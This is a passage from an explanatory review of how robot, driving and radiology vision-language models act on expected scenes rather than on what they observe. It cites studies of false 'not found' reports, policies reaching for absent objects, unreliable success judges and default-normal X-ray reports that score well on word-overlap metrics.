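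Some agents reported "not found" too early. Su and colleagues explain that training on example routes gives an agent no clear signal that a search is finished. Their main score therefore multiplies success by the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, and penalizes searches much shorter or longer than a reference search. The best score was 6.1%. In 55.7% of the false "not found" reports from their own system, the agent had never reached the right room.

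An agent's report that an object is missing is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge of its own location. An agent that mistakes a pantry for the kitchen may correctly see no plate and still wrongly tell the user that there is no plate in the kitchen.

Instructions can also be wrong or vague about the route. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) describes common mistakes, such as "left" for "right" or the wrong room. *NavTrust* (2026) reports that seven navigation systems performed substantially worse with altered instructions and degraded camera or depth images. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) scored how much unclear directions affected each run, with a lower score meaning a worse effect. Failed runs averaged 51.7 and successful ones 77.3. Vague wording may not have caused the failures, because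 complicated routes are harder both to describe and to follow.

### When to refuse, search or ask

A robot should refuse a task immediately only if it can already tell that the task is impossible. Chakraborty and colleagues could treat an empty plan as the correct answer because their object lists were complete. A photograph of one side of a kitchen does not show what is in the drawers, so a robot that cannot see the scissors should usually look for them before refusing.

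A robot can use Bayes' rule to decide when to stop looking. Suppose it starts 90% confident that the scissors are in the kitchen, and a search would find them 80% of the time if they were there. An unsuccessful search lowers the odds from 9 to 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, or 64%. A second independent search lowers them to 0.36, or 26%, and by then it is probably better to search another room. If the robot had started at 50%, one unsuccessful search would have lowered its confidence to 17%. Looking at the same counter twice doesn't count as two independent searches, because scissors in a closed drawer stay hidden both times.

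The robot in *Knowing Where to Look* (2026) uses a vision-language model to estimate which kinds of objects occur together, turns the estimates into a map of probabilities, and updates the map from its sensors. It then chooses the action that should give it the most information about where the object it is looking for is, which may include opening a container. Many robots cannot yet search inside containers. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five policies that output movements directly, and none retrieved an object from a closed container in 500 simulated scenes.

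Some benchmarks count sensible searching as a failure. Yeke and colleagues' list of GPT-5.4's failures includes 430 responses that invented a target, such as a red card beside a box, and 287 that proposed to search for the object and pick it up once found. Unlike inventing a card, proposing a search makes no false claim about the scene, provided that the robot reports back if it finds nothing.

It makes sense for a robot to ask the user when looking cannot settle the matter. If there are several wooden blocks on the table and the user says to move "the wooden block", searching won't reveal which one they meant. The six main models in Yeke and colleagues' test acted anyway in about 97% of such cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in all 420. This mistake does little harm with blocks but could do a great deal with medicine bottles. The robot should also ask before it substitutes one object for another,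 as in the shower example.

A robot that asks the user about everything takes up their time and is not much help. *I2EDL* (2024) describes an agent that asks the user about suspected mistakes in a route, and it scores agents on their success while penalizing the number of questions. *AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate vision-language model to monitor whether the robot's progress matches its instruction and to request help when it does not. This raised the success rates of all three navigation systems tested.

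The user may also be wrong about where an object is. Su and colleagues cite a psychology study in which people misremembered an object's location about one time in seven. A request for the plate in the kitchen is good evidence that the home has a plate, but weaker evidence that the plate is in the kitchen. If the robot can't find the plate, the most useful response is to report which rooms it searched and ask whether the plate could be somewhere else.

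## Robot and driving models that carry on when the camera contradicts them

A planner writes down what the robot should do, so anyone can compare the objects in its plan with the objects in the room. A *vision-language-action policy* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements without a written plan, usually in a short sequence called an action chunk. The robot carries out part of the chunk, then the policy receives new images and outputs another. The planners that Chakraborty and colleagues tested named missing appliances in their goals. A policy that makes the same mistake reaches for the missing object without naming it first.

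Like a prior-driven report, a robot arm's reach can follow what usually happens in a familiar scene and stay the same when the evidence changes. The movement is not strictly a report, because the arm makes no statement. This also makes the error harder to catch in time, since there is no sentence to check before the arm moves.

### When the scene gives the task away

Developers usually train these policies on demonstrations of a robot doing each task. A policy can learn the right movements without using the instruction, just as a vision-language model can learn the right answers without using the image. A policy that ignores the instruction loses only the information that the scene doesn't already provide.

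LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for robot arms, includes one suite where the scene reveals the task and another where it doesn't. In the Object suite, each of the ten scenes has its own set of groceries and a single task, so a policy can tell which item to pick up without using the instruction. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one kitchen layout. A policy that ignored the instruction would have to guess among ten equally common tasks, with a log loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per guess. Policies trained on LIBERO should therefore learn to follow instructions in the Goal suite, but not necessarily in the Object suite.

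### Reaching for an object that is gone

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered LIBERO's scenes and instructions to test whether three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, would adapt. Such policies complete more than 90% of the standard tasks. In one task, the robot arm has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the team removed the bottle, the arm still reached to grasp at the spot where the bottle usually stands. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement.

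These are single examples, and the team does not report how often each behavior occurred. The team did find that OpenVLA and π0 almost never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position. π0.5, a larger model with more varied training data, still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

The policies do need their cameras, though. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, cut off the cameras partway through 18 simulated kitchen tasks and counted only scenes that the policy could complete with all cameras working. When every camera was cut off 30% of the way through, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 completed none of its pick-and-place scenes and 11% of its small-appliance scenes. General-purpose models, by contrast, kept most of their benchmark accuracy without images.

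A difference in how much the scenes vary could explain both results. LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so a policy can use the images to recognize the scene and then repeat the movement it learned for that scene. The kitchen tasks vary much more from scene to scene, so no single movement would work. A policy can therefore depend heavily on its cameras and still reach for a bottle that is not there.

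### Instructions that name a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. They tested four policies in LIBERO's Object suite and two of them on real robots in six scenes. The table shows how often the arm went for each object.

| Setting | Policy | Object named in the new instruction | Object named in the original instruction |
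|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The camera did not contradict the policies in this experiment. The instruction did, and the familiar scene outweighed it.

The Goal suite gave the opposite result, as the training argument predicts. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, and the models completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs. Training on scenes that allow several tasks should therefore make a policy respond more to language, although the two studies used different versions of the model.

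The results also qualify the claim that nonsense instructions leave the movement unchanged. When Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% in the Goal suite. Language clearly affects the movement even where the scene makes the task obvious. But an arm that fails the intended task may still complete another. When Jang and colleagues gave π0.5 the instruction "xxx" in the Goal suite, it completed the intended task in 10.5% of runs and some task in 86.5%.

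Jiang, Cao and colleagues then looked inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. A simple classifier could identify the newly named object from the models' internal activations almost perfectly. Those activations came from the words of the instruction, which included the object's name, so the result shows only that the models hadn't lost the name altogether. By an attention-based measure, the instruction supplied only 26 to 28% of the input to π0.5's movements on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. After fine-tuning on robot tasks, the activations for the instructions clustered by scene in the middle layers, instead of by target object as they had before.

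This resembles the earlier finding that models encode a banana's blue color but still output "yellow". The team does not claim to have shown what causes the failure.

### Movement without a task

Jang and colleagues also tested what policies do when given no task. They ran six policies from 200 starting positions in the Goal suite, changing only the instruction. A policy counted as holding still if the arm moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed nothing. With an empty instruction, no policy ever held still.

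| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed some task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, trained further by the team | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but its gripper touched the stove in 198 of the 200 runs. Starting from identical scenes, π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate and NVIDIA's GR00T put it on the cabinet. A policy's default action therefore depends on the model and its training as well as on the kitchen.

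The two GR00T versions also never held the arm still when given impossible instructions. Told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", they completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of runs. The version that the team had trained further completed a task in 63.5% of runs when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene.

The training data probably explain this. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with a completed task, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The policies therefore have no examples of waiting, just as the vision-language models had no examples of a missing image.

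The team tried three remedies:

- **A sentence in the instruction.** They added "if no task is given do not move" to the start. No policy held still, and SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
- **A gate.** Before the arm moves, the software compares the policy's first action chunk for the given instruction with its chunk for an empty one. If they differ by no more than the policy's normal random variation, the arm stays put. This held the arm on at least 96% of empty, vague and nonsense instructions for five policies. For π0.5 it let through up to 34% of the nonsense ones and cut success on real tasks from 96.0% to 73.5%.
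- **Training to wait.** They replaced 15% of the instructions in GR00T's training data with empty, vague or random text and made holding still the right answer. The resulting policies completed no task in 1,800 runs with such instructions. But the arm often drifted more than 5 cm, and how often depended on the random seed used in training.

Training the policies to wait did not help when the instruction named an absent object. They still completed some task in 66 to 70% of those runs. Similarly, training on black images had stopped a vision-language model from inventing answers about black images but not about wrong images. In both cases the model learned to recognize the kind of input it was trained on, not to check whether the request fitted the scene.

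Jiang, Xu and colleagues trained policies to keep going without their cameras by marking cameras as missing in about 40% of the training examples. When every camera failed 60% of the way through a task, GR00T N1.5 kept 23% of its successes with small appliances before this training and 53% after it. If only the outside cameras fail, a separate model predicts what they would show and feeds these pictures to the policy. Because the pictures are expectations rather than observations, the system checks them. It also predicts the view from the wrist camera, compares this with the real wrist image, and discards the predicted pictures if the two disagree too much.

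A robot that can finish placing a cup after a camera fails is useful. But the benchmark counts only completed tasks, so it does not measure what happens if someone puts a hand in the way after the cameras go dark.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Jang and colleagues used a single simulated kitchen and no hazardous tasks, so their rates don't predict how often a household robot would act unasked. Simulators also reproduce a scene almost exactly on each run, so a memorized movement succeeds more often than it would in a real home. The real-robot tests are small, but they show that the preference for the familiar object also occurs outside simulation. The camera-failure test on a real AgiBot G2 robot had four tasks, with ten trials per task in each condition, and the trained policy did better than the original in every condition with a missing camera.

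### Driving answers without a usable picture

Driving researchers also use vision-language models to describe traffic and explain what the car should do, so the models' expectations again appear in words. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built the DriveBench benchmark to test whether such answers depend on the picture. They tested 12 models on questions about real road scenes in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur and a failed camera, and a text-only setting with completely black images.

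Damaged images barely affected most models, but they lowered human volunteers' scores a lot. On multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, GPT-4o got 59.0% right with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, so the models' steady scores were not a sign of robustness. Humans got 93.3% right with clean images. Some models did rely on the picture. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% with clean images to 23.5% with black ones, below the 33% expected from guessing.

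The questions often named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which helped the models guess the object's likely direction of travel. In the data used to build DriveBench, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next movement. DriveBench has a more balanced mix of answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed.

Open-ended answers given with and without a visible scene were even harder to tell apart. GPT-4o's planning advice scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. GPT-3.5 graded the advice, and suggestions such as keeping a safe distance sound reasonable on almost any road.

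When a question mentioned the damage, for example by referring to a snowy day, many models became less accurate, partly because some now said the image was too poor to answer from. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize damage but rarely mention it unprompted, though the wording alone might also have made the models more cautious. Asking the models to identify the damage was a better test. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 identified motion blur correctly about 80% of the time, yet its driving answers hardly changed.

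The models are old, and none of their answers controlled a car. When selecting questions, the team also favored ones that GPT-4o could interpret correctly.

### Pairing each question with missing evidence

A black image is an extreme case, and more often the camera works but does not show what the question requires. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) uses two versions of each question. One includes the camera views and moments needed to answer, and the other withholds at least one of them. For example, a model may need earlier frames to tell whether a car is moving. Without them, the car remains visible, but the model should abstain.

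The table gives results for five open models on 2,830 pairs. A pair counts as a success only if the model answers correctly with the evidence and abstains without it.

| Model | Correct with the evidence | Answered without the evidence | Both versions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
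| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

On questions about movement, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83.2% of the time when it had the evidence, but it handled only 1.1% of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy on the ordinary questions doesn't reveal this failure. Some of its unsupported answers were probably true by chance, since most cars that look parked are parked.

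Training on such pairs raised Gemma's share of correctly handled pairs to 82.4%, and the trained model answered without the evidence only 0.6% of the time. Its accuracy with the evidence also rose, from 67.3% to 82.9%, whereas some of the models that Ahmed and colleagues taught to decline became less accurate on valid questions. The test pairs came from the same collection of recordings and the same procedure as the training pairs, so the gain may be smaller when evidence goes missing in other ways. A car in traffic also has to respond to missing evidence with an action, such as slowing down until it can see, rather than simply abstain.

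### Models that judge whether a robot succeeded

Robotics researchers run thousands of attempts and increasingly ask a vision-language model to judge from each recording whether the robot succeeded. They may use the verdict to reward the policy, select its training data or decide whether the robot should try again. A *false success*, a failed attempt that the model marks as successful, therefore teaches the policy to repeat a movement that failed.

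*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 judges could tell whether a robot's attempt at a task had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them recordings of real robots. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when success depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its socket, none scored above 0.60.

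In its written reasoning, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model whose reasoning the team could inspect, tended to assume success when the recording was ambiguous, even though 54% of the attempts failed. More reasoning did not remove the bias. Cropping the recording to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score by only about two points.

*Guardian* (2025) directly reports how often a judge trained specifically to detect robot failures mistook them for successes. The judge recognized 91% of successful attempts but also passed 24% of failed ones. It caught 96% of the attempts in which the robot made no progress, but only 61% of those in which the robot moved the right object and left it in the wrong place or state.

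As with OS-Themis, the share of approvals that are wrong grows with the failure rate. If half of the attempts fail, about 21% of the attempts Guardian approves are failures. If 80% fail, as they might early in training, about 51% are.

A robot's own sensors can mislead it in the same way. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that judged its success from joint movements alone. Bedi shifted the objects slightly to cause failures. Among the attempts the robot recorded as successes, 47.6% of cube handovers and 31.8% of peg insertions had failed. A detector that used a camera image of the final state caught 99% of these false successes for the cube and 94% for the peg. It would probably catch fewer with a real camera, because it was trained on the same two tasks and only had to find a colored object in a clean simulated image.

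Judges can also score highly on real recordings of familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a judge trained on more than 52,000 attempts and tested on 268 new ones by one model of robot arm. Such a judge may do worse elsewhere. Guardian's figures on its own test sets correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 84%, but it averaged 63% across FailBench's sources.

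In simulation, the program knows where every object is, but its rule for success can still be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control robots, cites an analysis which found that about a quarter of one system's failed runs involved a success condition that the instruction didn't mention or that contradicted it. On real robots, force sensors might show whether a peg is fully in its socket when the camera can't. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but none of the judges used either. In Bedi's simulation, adding force data to the joint data made no measurable difference.

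## How report generators learn to write normal reports

Like the driving model that answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed, some radiology report generators write much the same normal report for patient after patient. A *default-normal report* is a medical report that states normal findings because they are usual, not because the image shows them. Most of its sentences are true, since most findings in most scans are normal. The usual methods of training and scoring report generators have often rewarded such reports.

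### Training on scans and their reports

Hospital archives supply the training data, because each scan already has a report that a radiologist wrote. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *SemEnrich*, describe the standard method for chest X-rays. The model has the usual image encoder and language model, and it learns to predict each token of the report from the X-ray and the report so far. Training minimizes

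loss = −(1/*n*) × sum over *t* of log *p*(*y*ₜ | image, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the report's token at position *t* and *n* is the number of tokens. This is the cross-entropy loss described earlier, applied to each token of the report.

The average counts every token equally, so in "There is no pneumothorax", the word "no" has the same weight as "there", even though it can determine whether a patient needs urgent treatment.

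Normal sentences are also common and repetitive. *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 76% of the sentences in a public collection of X-ray reports from Indiana University describe no abnormality. Abnormal sentences vary more, because they give the type, place and size of the problem. Suppose a model puts the chance of clear lungs at 45% and the chance of an abnormality at 55%, spread evenly over six possible descriptions. The most probable next word after "The lungs are" is then "clear", even though an abnormality is more likely overall.

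Nazarov, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) write in *On the Importance of Image Encoding in Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* that models trained in this way often generate the most frequent word sequences, using features that most of the images share, and fail to detect abnormalities.

### Accuracy without sensitivity

*Sensitivity* is the share of real abnormalities that a system reports, and *specificity* is the share of normal cases that it reports as normal. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). One generator always writes "no pneumothorax". Another reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a shadow that appears in 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others.

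| | Always "no pneumothorax" | Reports the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 49 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 94.7% |

The generator that ignores the image is more accurate. A system can beat it on accuracy only by raising more correct alarms than false ones, which is difficult when a finding is rare.

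The same arithmetic applies to a model that weighs the image correctly. The prior odds against a collapsed lung are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1, and the shadow has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, so a model that sees the shadow should put the chance of a collapsed lung at about 25%. "No pneumothorax" is still the more probable sentence, so a model that always writes the more probable sentence will write it for all 1,000 patients. A radiologist could instead write that a small pneumothorax is possible and ask for another image.

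### Reports written without the image

Two studies from the early 2020s tested how well a report could score without using the image. In one, Pino and colleagues gave every patient the same report, built from common normal sentences. In their example, the patient had an enlarged heart and overinflated lungs, but the report described a heart of normal size, clear lungs, and no pneumothorax or pleural effusion. Two of its three sentences were wrong, yet it scored 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L, two standard measures of word overlap that run from 0 to 1.

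BLEU measures how much of the generated text also appears in the radiologist's report. It counts matching single words and runs of two, three and four words, and penalizes a generated report shorter than the original. With full stops counted as words, the constant report shares 15 of its 21 words with the original, 12 of its 20 two-word runs, 9 of its 19 three-word runs and 6 of its 18 four-word runs. BLEU-1 uses only the single words, and BLEU-4 combines all four counts. After a penalty of about 9% for length, the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 is 0.56.

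ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both reports in the same order, even if other words come in between. Here that series has 15 words, which is 71% of the constant report and 65% of the original. ROUGE-L combines the two percentages, with more weight on the second. Writing "normal" where the radiologist wrote "enlarged" lowers the score no more than any other change of wording, and much of the overlap comes from the last sentence, which is correct.

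Across the whole test set, the constant report averaged 0.289 on BLEU and 0.357 on ROUGE-L, while the best published systems in the comparison reached 0.310 and 0.380. It got 91.5% of the labels for 14 chest conditions right, and the best published system got 91.6%. Pino and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for a system that cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones. The constant report scored exactly 0.500, and the two image-based models the team trained scored 0.505 and 0.508.

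Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, searched the training data for the single report that would score best if given to every patient. On the Indiana X-rays, giving every patient that report achieved a diagnostic accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.877 for *Show, Attend and Tell*, a standard image-captioning model that used the X-rays.

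The accuracy is so high partly because it is an average over 14 conditions. For a patient with one of them, a completely normal report gets 13 of the 14 labels right, or 93%. Even among patients with abnormal X-rays, the single report scored about 0.90, compared with 0.855 for the captioning model.

Babar and colleagues then shuffled the captioning model's reports among patients. Its accuracy fell only from 0.870 to 0.862, so the reports contained little that was specific to the patient. The team also assembled a text from the most frequent words in the training reports. It was ungrammatical and meaningless, but its BLEU-1 score was 0.508, compared with 0.364 for the best model they trained.

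Training a model to maximize the accuracy score did not help much. On MIMIC-CXR, a larger collection from one US medical center, an earlier system that used this accuracy as its reward scored 0.868, while using the best single report for every image scored 0.871.

These models are much weaker than current ones, so the two studies are better evidence about the scores than about what report generators can do now. But a newer model shows the same pattern. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B on 60,000 chest X-rays and tested it on 2,000. When the model always picked the most probable token, it produced only about six distinct reports for 2,000 patients (0.3%), whereas 82% of the radiologists' reports were distinct. Sampling tokens at random from the model's probabilities made nearly all the reports distinct, but ROUGE-L fell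 from 0.29 to between 0.14 and 0.19.

Sampling hides the default without correcting it. If a model gives pneumothorax a probability of 2% for every patient, sampling will report pneumothorax in about 2% of them, chosen at random. The reports will look more individual, but the sensitivity will be only 2%.

### What silence in a report means

Radiologists describe abnormalities in detail and often leave out normal findings. If a report doesn't mention the heart, the heart may have been normal, or the radiologist may not have assessed it. In both cases, any probability the model gives to a sentence about the heart increases the training loss, even if that sentence would have been true. The model therefore learns what radiologists tend to mention as well as what they see.

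The same ambiguity affects the labels that researchers extract from reports. CheXbert, a widely used program for extracting them, marks each of 14 conditions as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (*ReEvalMed*, 2025). A blank can mean the organ was normal or was not examined.

Gulluk and Gevaert tried to fill the gaps in the training reports. They grouped the reports' sentences by meaning, and a language model labeled each group normal or abnormal. They then added a normal sentence to a report if that sentence had appeared in other reports alongside each finding already there. For example, a report of a suspected mass near the right lung gained a sentence stating that the bones looked intact.

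They applied this method to 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports and added normal findings to 58.8% of them, an average of 1.2 sentences each. These were the most frequent additions:

| Added finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Normal heart size | 22.0% |
| No bone abnormalities | 21.8% |
| Neither fluid around the lungs nor a collapsed lung | 19.6% |
| No pneumothorax | 11.0% |
| Normal blood vessels in the lungs | 8.2% |

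The method added "no pneumothorax" because that sentence usually accompanies the rest of the report, which means the additions are themselves based on expectation. It never used the X-rays, and no radiologist checked the additions, so the 58.8% is not a measured rate of omission. Most of the additions are probably true, but some will be false, for instance if a radiologist did not comment on a small pneumothorax that an earlier report had already described.

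Training on the fuller reports raised a model's F1 score on the CheXbert labels from 52.7 to 55.8 out of 100. On a larger collection from 79 sites, the average over five language models rose from 36.0 to 36.9, less than the typical variation between training runs. Adding randomly chosen sentences instead lowered the average to 28.2, so the choice of sentences mattered.

F1 combines omissions and false alarms in one score, so these results don't show whether the models missed fewer abnormalities. The additions could help or hurt. A model trained on fuller reports has learned to comment on the lining of the lungs in every report, so it has more chances to mention a pneumothorax. But the additions also make normal sentences an even larger majority of the training text, and a model that would have left out a pneumothorax may now make the worse error of writing that there is none.

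### Scores that count findings

Newer metrics compare the medical content of two reports instead of their wording. *EditGRPO* (2025) summarizes the main ones. CheXbert compares disease labels, RadGraph compares medical terms and whether each report affirms or denies them, and GREEN uses a language model to find matches and errors. All three count writing "normal" for "enlarged" as a mistake, but they differ in how much credit they give for normal sentences.

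*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula for GREEN:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

When a model's report is scored against a radiologist's, the normal findings they agree on count as matches. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) in the left lung but agreed with the radiologist's normal findings. It scored 0.833, as five matches and one error would. The team then summarized the normal findings in the radiologist's report in fewer words, and a radiologist confirmed that the meaning was the same. Scored against this shorter version, the model's report, with the same granuloma missing, got 0.

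A default-normal report can therefore score well on GREEN by getting many normal findings right. *RadAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for reading chest CT scans, warns that a template full of normal findings can score well even if it misses the main abnormality.

*CRIMSON* (2026) proposes a metric that removes most of this credit. It weights findings by severity and gives a normal template a score of 0 if the patient has any abnormality. A report with more errors than correct findings scores below 0. In the paper's own tests of how metrics handle normal findings, CRIMSON passed three, CheXbert passed two, and GREEN, RadGraph, BLEU and ROUGE-L passed none.

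But a correct normal report still scores 1 under CRIMSON. About 70% of the Indiana reports are normal, so a generator that always wrote a normal report would average about 0.70 on them. Researchers can see this weakness only by scoring the abnormal cases separately. MIMIC-ABN, a test set whose reports contain only abnormal findings, tests for it more directly.

Ignoring normal findings would also be a mistake. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) criticizes the standard clinical scores for leaving out negative findings and proposes a separate score for them. A doctor who orders an X-ray for chest pain wants to know if there is no pneumothorax. A separate score gives credit for reporting this, while an average over all findings would let that credit offset a missed abnormality.

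A better metric affects training only if developers use it to choose between model versions or as a reward. The 2026 paper that gives the GREEN formula uses a reward based on RadGraph, which counts a correct statement that a finding is absent as a match. A model can therefore still earn reward by writing sentences that report normal findings.

### Stronger image encoders

A better encoder gives the language model stronger evidence. If the shadow in the earlier example appeared in only 1% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, its likelihood ratio would be 80 instead of 16. The probability of a collapsed lung when the shadow is present would then be about 62%, and a sentence reporting pneumothorax would become the more probable one. Training would still favor normal sentences, but the evidence would outweigh that in these cases.

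Gains from better encoders have been modest. Nazarov and colleagues raised a generator's F1 from 0.169 to 0.220 by first training its encoders to recognize diseases. *GreenRFM* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.159 and 0.234 for chest CT when only the encoder changed, and the encoder with the best BLEU score was not the most clinically accurate. Chest X-ray reports generated with the newer *RadJEPA* encoder scored about 0.02 higher on GREEN than those generated with the next-best encoder.

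Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found evidence that a report generator can fail to use information its encoder provides. They compared three encoders for chest CT. A simple classifier that used the encoders' output directly had an F1 of 0.385 with the weakest encoder and 0.512 with the strongest. A report generator trained end to end on the same three encoders scored 0.189, 0.184 and 0.193, so the stronger encoders' extra information about disease did not reach the text. The models that encoded the color of a blue banana and still answered "yellow" failed in a similar way.

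Normal sentences can also damage the encoder. Many developers train encoders by contrastive learning, in which the model has to match each image to its own report in a batch. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, point out that "no pleural effusion" is true of many images in the batch, but the training treats only one pairing as correct. If 40 texts in a batch are equally true of an image, an encoder that relies only on medical content can at best give each a probability of 1/40, which leaves a loss of ln 40 ≈ 3.7. To lower the loss further, it has to use something else that links the image to its own report, such as a marker at the edge of the film or a medical device.

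Gao and colleagues observed this drift when they tested whether an encoder's attention fell on the heart when the text mentioned an enlarged heart. It did in 39.4% of cases when the encoder was at its best, but in only 21.3% at the end of training, even though the loss had kept falling. Their correction counts every text that is true of the image as a match, and it largely removed the late decline in accuracy. This removes one cause of encoders ignoring disease, but the language model that writes the report is still trained with the same loss.

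### Giving abnormal cases more weight

Developers can change the incentive by making rare abnormalities count for more in training. In the example with 20 collapsed lungs among 1,000 X-rays, if each collapsed lung counts 49 times as much as each normal case, the two groups have equal total weight. A model that ignores the image then does best by giving each answer a probability of one half, so always answering "no" is no longer a good strategy.

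These weights also cause more false alarms. They make the model treat the prior odds as even, so the shadow, with a likelihood ratio of 16, raises its probability of a collapsed lung to 94%, and it reports one whenever it detects the shadow. It finds 16 of the 20 collapsed lungs, but 49 of its 65 alarms are false. The real risk for a patient with the shadow is still about 25%.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used this kind of weighting in CLarGen, a system that separates detection from writing. A detector looks for 18 conditions in a chest CT scan. It was trained with more weight on rare conditions and on cases it got wrong. The system then retrieves five existing reports that match the scan and the detected conditions, and a medical language model writes the new report from the list of conditions and the retrieved reports. The team did not train this language model on the CT reports, so it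 could not learn their most common template.

The comparison with CT-CHAT, a generator trained end to end, shows how much the choice of score matters:

| | CT-CHAT | CLarGen |
|---|---|---|
| Scans given the single most common report | 28.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of real findings reported | 16.4% | 64.6% |
| Share of reported findings that were real | 49.3% | 40.5% |
| F1 | 0.189 | 0.486 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.382 | 0.298 |

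CLarGen found about four times as many of the abnormalities as the other system, with somewhat more false alarms among its findings, but it scored worse on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. A developer who chose between the two by that score would pick the system that gave more than a quarter of the patients the same normal report.

The separation removes the incentive only for the 18 conditions that the detector covers. For anything else, the language model has only the retrieved reports to work from, and those describe other patients. The test used a single collection of chest scans.

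## Findings that current models invent and miss in scans

Models trained to write hospital reports tend to miss disease, while many general-purpose models describe disease in healthy patients. The wording of the request explains part of the difference. Some models make both errors, depending on the finding.

### Six models on 856 chest X-rays

HalluCXR uses 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients in MIMIC-CXR. Wang and Li tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, three open models (InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL) and BiomedCLIP, which lists the findings that best match the image instead of writing freely. They gave each model three requests for every X-ray: describe all findings, answer yes or no about one named finding, and give a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the image.

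One program extracted 12 kinds of abnormality from the original radiologists' reports, which served as the correct answers, and a second searched the models' 15,408 responses for the same 12. On 250 responses that people also checked, the second program's results closely matched theirs (an F1 score of 0.959). The share of responses with at least one fabrication or omission ranged from 61.9% for BiomedCLIP to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL.

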